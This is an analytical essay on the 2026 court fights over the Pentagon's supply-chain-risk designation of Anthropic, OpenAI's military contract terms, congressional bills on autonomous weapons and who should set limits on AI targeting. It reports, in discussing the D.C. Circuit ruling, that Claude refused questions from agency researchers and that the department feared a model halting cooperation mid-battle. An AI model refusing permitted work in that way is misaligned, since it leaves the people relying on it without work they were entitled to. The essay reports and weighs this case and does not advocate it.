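The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on 27 February and 3 March, and that Trump and Hegseth also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. It calls the government's record in support of these actions "slim".

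The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 26 March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation made under the other statute. It weighed a contained financial loss to one company against the risk of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

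The final rulings also had opposite outcomes. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation under the first statute, which concerns the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, and it issued a permanent injunction.

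On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority required no hostile motive because the statute behind this designation covers manipulation by "any person". The majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. It also held that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

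According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that an operation the department might carry out would breach the company's terms of use. That objection seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular operations. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people might die if the model stopped cooperating during a battle. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read this statute, too, as requiring malicious intent.

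Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced the designation first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

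Neither court decided whether a machine may select and attack people. The California judgment protects a company's right to argue for a limit, but the department may still stop buying from a company that insists on one under the Washington judgment.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the February deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes. Its published terms bar the department from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

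The limit in OpenAI's contract resembles Anthropic's but allows much more. Directive 3000.09, the department's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires appropriate human judgement but does not require a human to approve each attack. A drone that had passed both senior reviews could apparently use an OpenAI model to choose its own targets. OpenAI said the contract held the department to the rules in force at signing, even if the department changed them later. That protects against a later weakening of the directive, but the 2023 version already permits full autonomy.

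OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons. This makes it hard to use them in a drone that has to work without a communications link, but it does less to prevent a model on a distant server from picking targets for ordinary missiles. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software and weapons between detecting a target and striking it as a weapon system in its own right, and on that view it matters little where the model runs.

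### Bills in Congress

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act comes closest to a statutory list of decisions reserved for humans. As Slotkin presented it, the bill would forbid the department to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It covers both of Anthropic's limits and would apply whichever company the department buys from. Much would depend on what counts as human authorisation, such as whether a person who switches on a sentry gun for the night has authorised every shot it fires.

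The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft largely follows a different text, a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It would put the senior review into law and repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but with more detail on what that involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. A central register would collect failures and near misses. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

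The supervision clause could restrict more than its drafters intend. Read strictly, it excludes a drone that searches for targets after jamming has cut its link, because nobody can then intervene. The department could reply that a drone has a method of termination if it breaks off by itself in certain circumstances. The final wording would have to make clear which reading is right.

The draft excludes only one decision outright, any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out. The shorter House version requires the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but gives it more discretion. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National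 Security Outlook* (2026), and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

| Rule | Attack on a target that no human has approved | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed after senior review, or in an exempt class | The department |
| Anthropic's terms | Not with Claude | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's terms | Not where law or department policy requires human control | OpenAI and the department together |
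| AI Guardrails Act | No killing without human authorisation | Congress |
| Senate committee draft | Allowed after review, if operators can supervise and intervene | Congress |

### Who may draw the line

The dispute mixed the question of which decisions are critical with the question of who has the authority to determine that, but answering one does not settle the other. Anthropic could be right that no current model should choose whom to kill and still have no right to impose that limit on an army. The department could also make a bad decision even if it is entitled to decide.

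The one good reason to listen to a supplier is that it knows its product. Amodei's argument about reliability is like a helicopter maker stating that the floor will bear four tonnes, which nobody would call usurping command. His argument about surveillance is like the maker selling helicopters on condition that the army never flies them to a particular war, which is making policy. The comparison is imperfect because a commander in an emergency may overload the helicopter at her own risk, while Anthropic's contract did not leave her that choice.

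The timing of a supplier's restriction also matters. An army that reads a restriction in a contract can buy from someone else before the fighting starts, but soldiers lose a tool they were counting on if a model refuses an order in the middle of a battle. The department's fear about loss of life is a strong argument against such surprise refusals but a weak one against a written limit that both sides have known about for two years. Trump's memorandum addresses surprise refusals by requiring that no company be able to disable a system the armed forces depend on. The D.C. Circuit treated surprise refusals and written limits as parts of one risk.

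Even so, a supplier's restrictions are an unreliable way to protect life. They bind only its own customers, and OpenAI's agreement showed how quickly a customer can switch suppliers. The supplier's managers can drop the restrictions when they need the revenue, and voters cannot remove those managers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government may now be able to use the statute against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company that fears this will probably not adopt such restrictions.

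Commanders know the most about the situation and answer for what happens in it, so they are well placed to decide whether a particular valley is clear enough for a particular weapon. They are poor judges of the limits of their own powers, especially during a war, and the department that wrote Directive 3000.09 can also rewrite it or waive its review. A legislature can publicly bind the department and all its suppliers at once, and a later government cannot undo a statute with a memorandum. Because a legislature is slow and knows less about the weapons, it has reason to reserve only a few decisions for humans and leave the rest to review. The people most at risk are usually foreigners who cannot vote in American elections, so international law has to protect them where Congress does not.

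### Whether a line based on reliability would last

Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly fire on one car in 10,000. Software that would wrongly fire on one in 2,000 fails any sensible test of reliability. If engineers cut its error rate to one in 40,000, the reliability objection no longer applies, even though nobody's views on killing have changed. Amodei's limit on weapons should disappear in the same way, because he qualified it with the word "today" in February 2026. He did not say what error rate would be low enough or who should measure it, so Anthropic could keep the limit for decades or drop it the following year without contradicting what he wrote.

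Some of the limit would remain even with better software, because reliability depends on what someone wants the machine to do. Trump's memorandum defines it as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". By that definition, a sentry gun required to shoot everyone who crosses a line is perfectly reliable if it does so. Better software makes a weapon more likely to meet a requirement, but people still have to decide whether the requirement is right. Hardly anyone disputes it when the target is a tank in an empty desert, so a limit based on reliability ought to no longer apply there once the software is good enough. But somebody would still have to decide how many residents' deaths to accept in an attack on the gun crew in the flats.

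Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, thinks the limit should always apply in close combat on land. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude. He argues that a soldier on a street has to infer whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and that no amount of data will turn a computer's pattern matching into that kind of judgement.

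Ramos's own story partly undercuts this argument. In Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same place. He authorised fire on it, but it was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He concedes that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His claim that machines cannot judge such scenes is a prediction, which researchers could test in the same way as Arkin's claim that robots can follow the rules of war better than soldiers. If software consistently judged these scenes better than soldiers, Ramos's argument about judgement would fail in the same way as Amodei's.

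But Ramos also remembers telling his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. A lower error rate would not replace that, because it would not settle who answers for the shot. A government that wants a human to answer for each decision to kill should state that as its reason. If its stated reason is instead that the machine is "not reliable enough", it should name the test, the conditions and the person who judges the result, and expect to let the machine fire when it passes.
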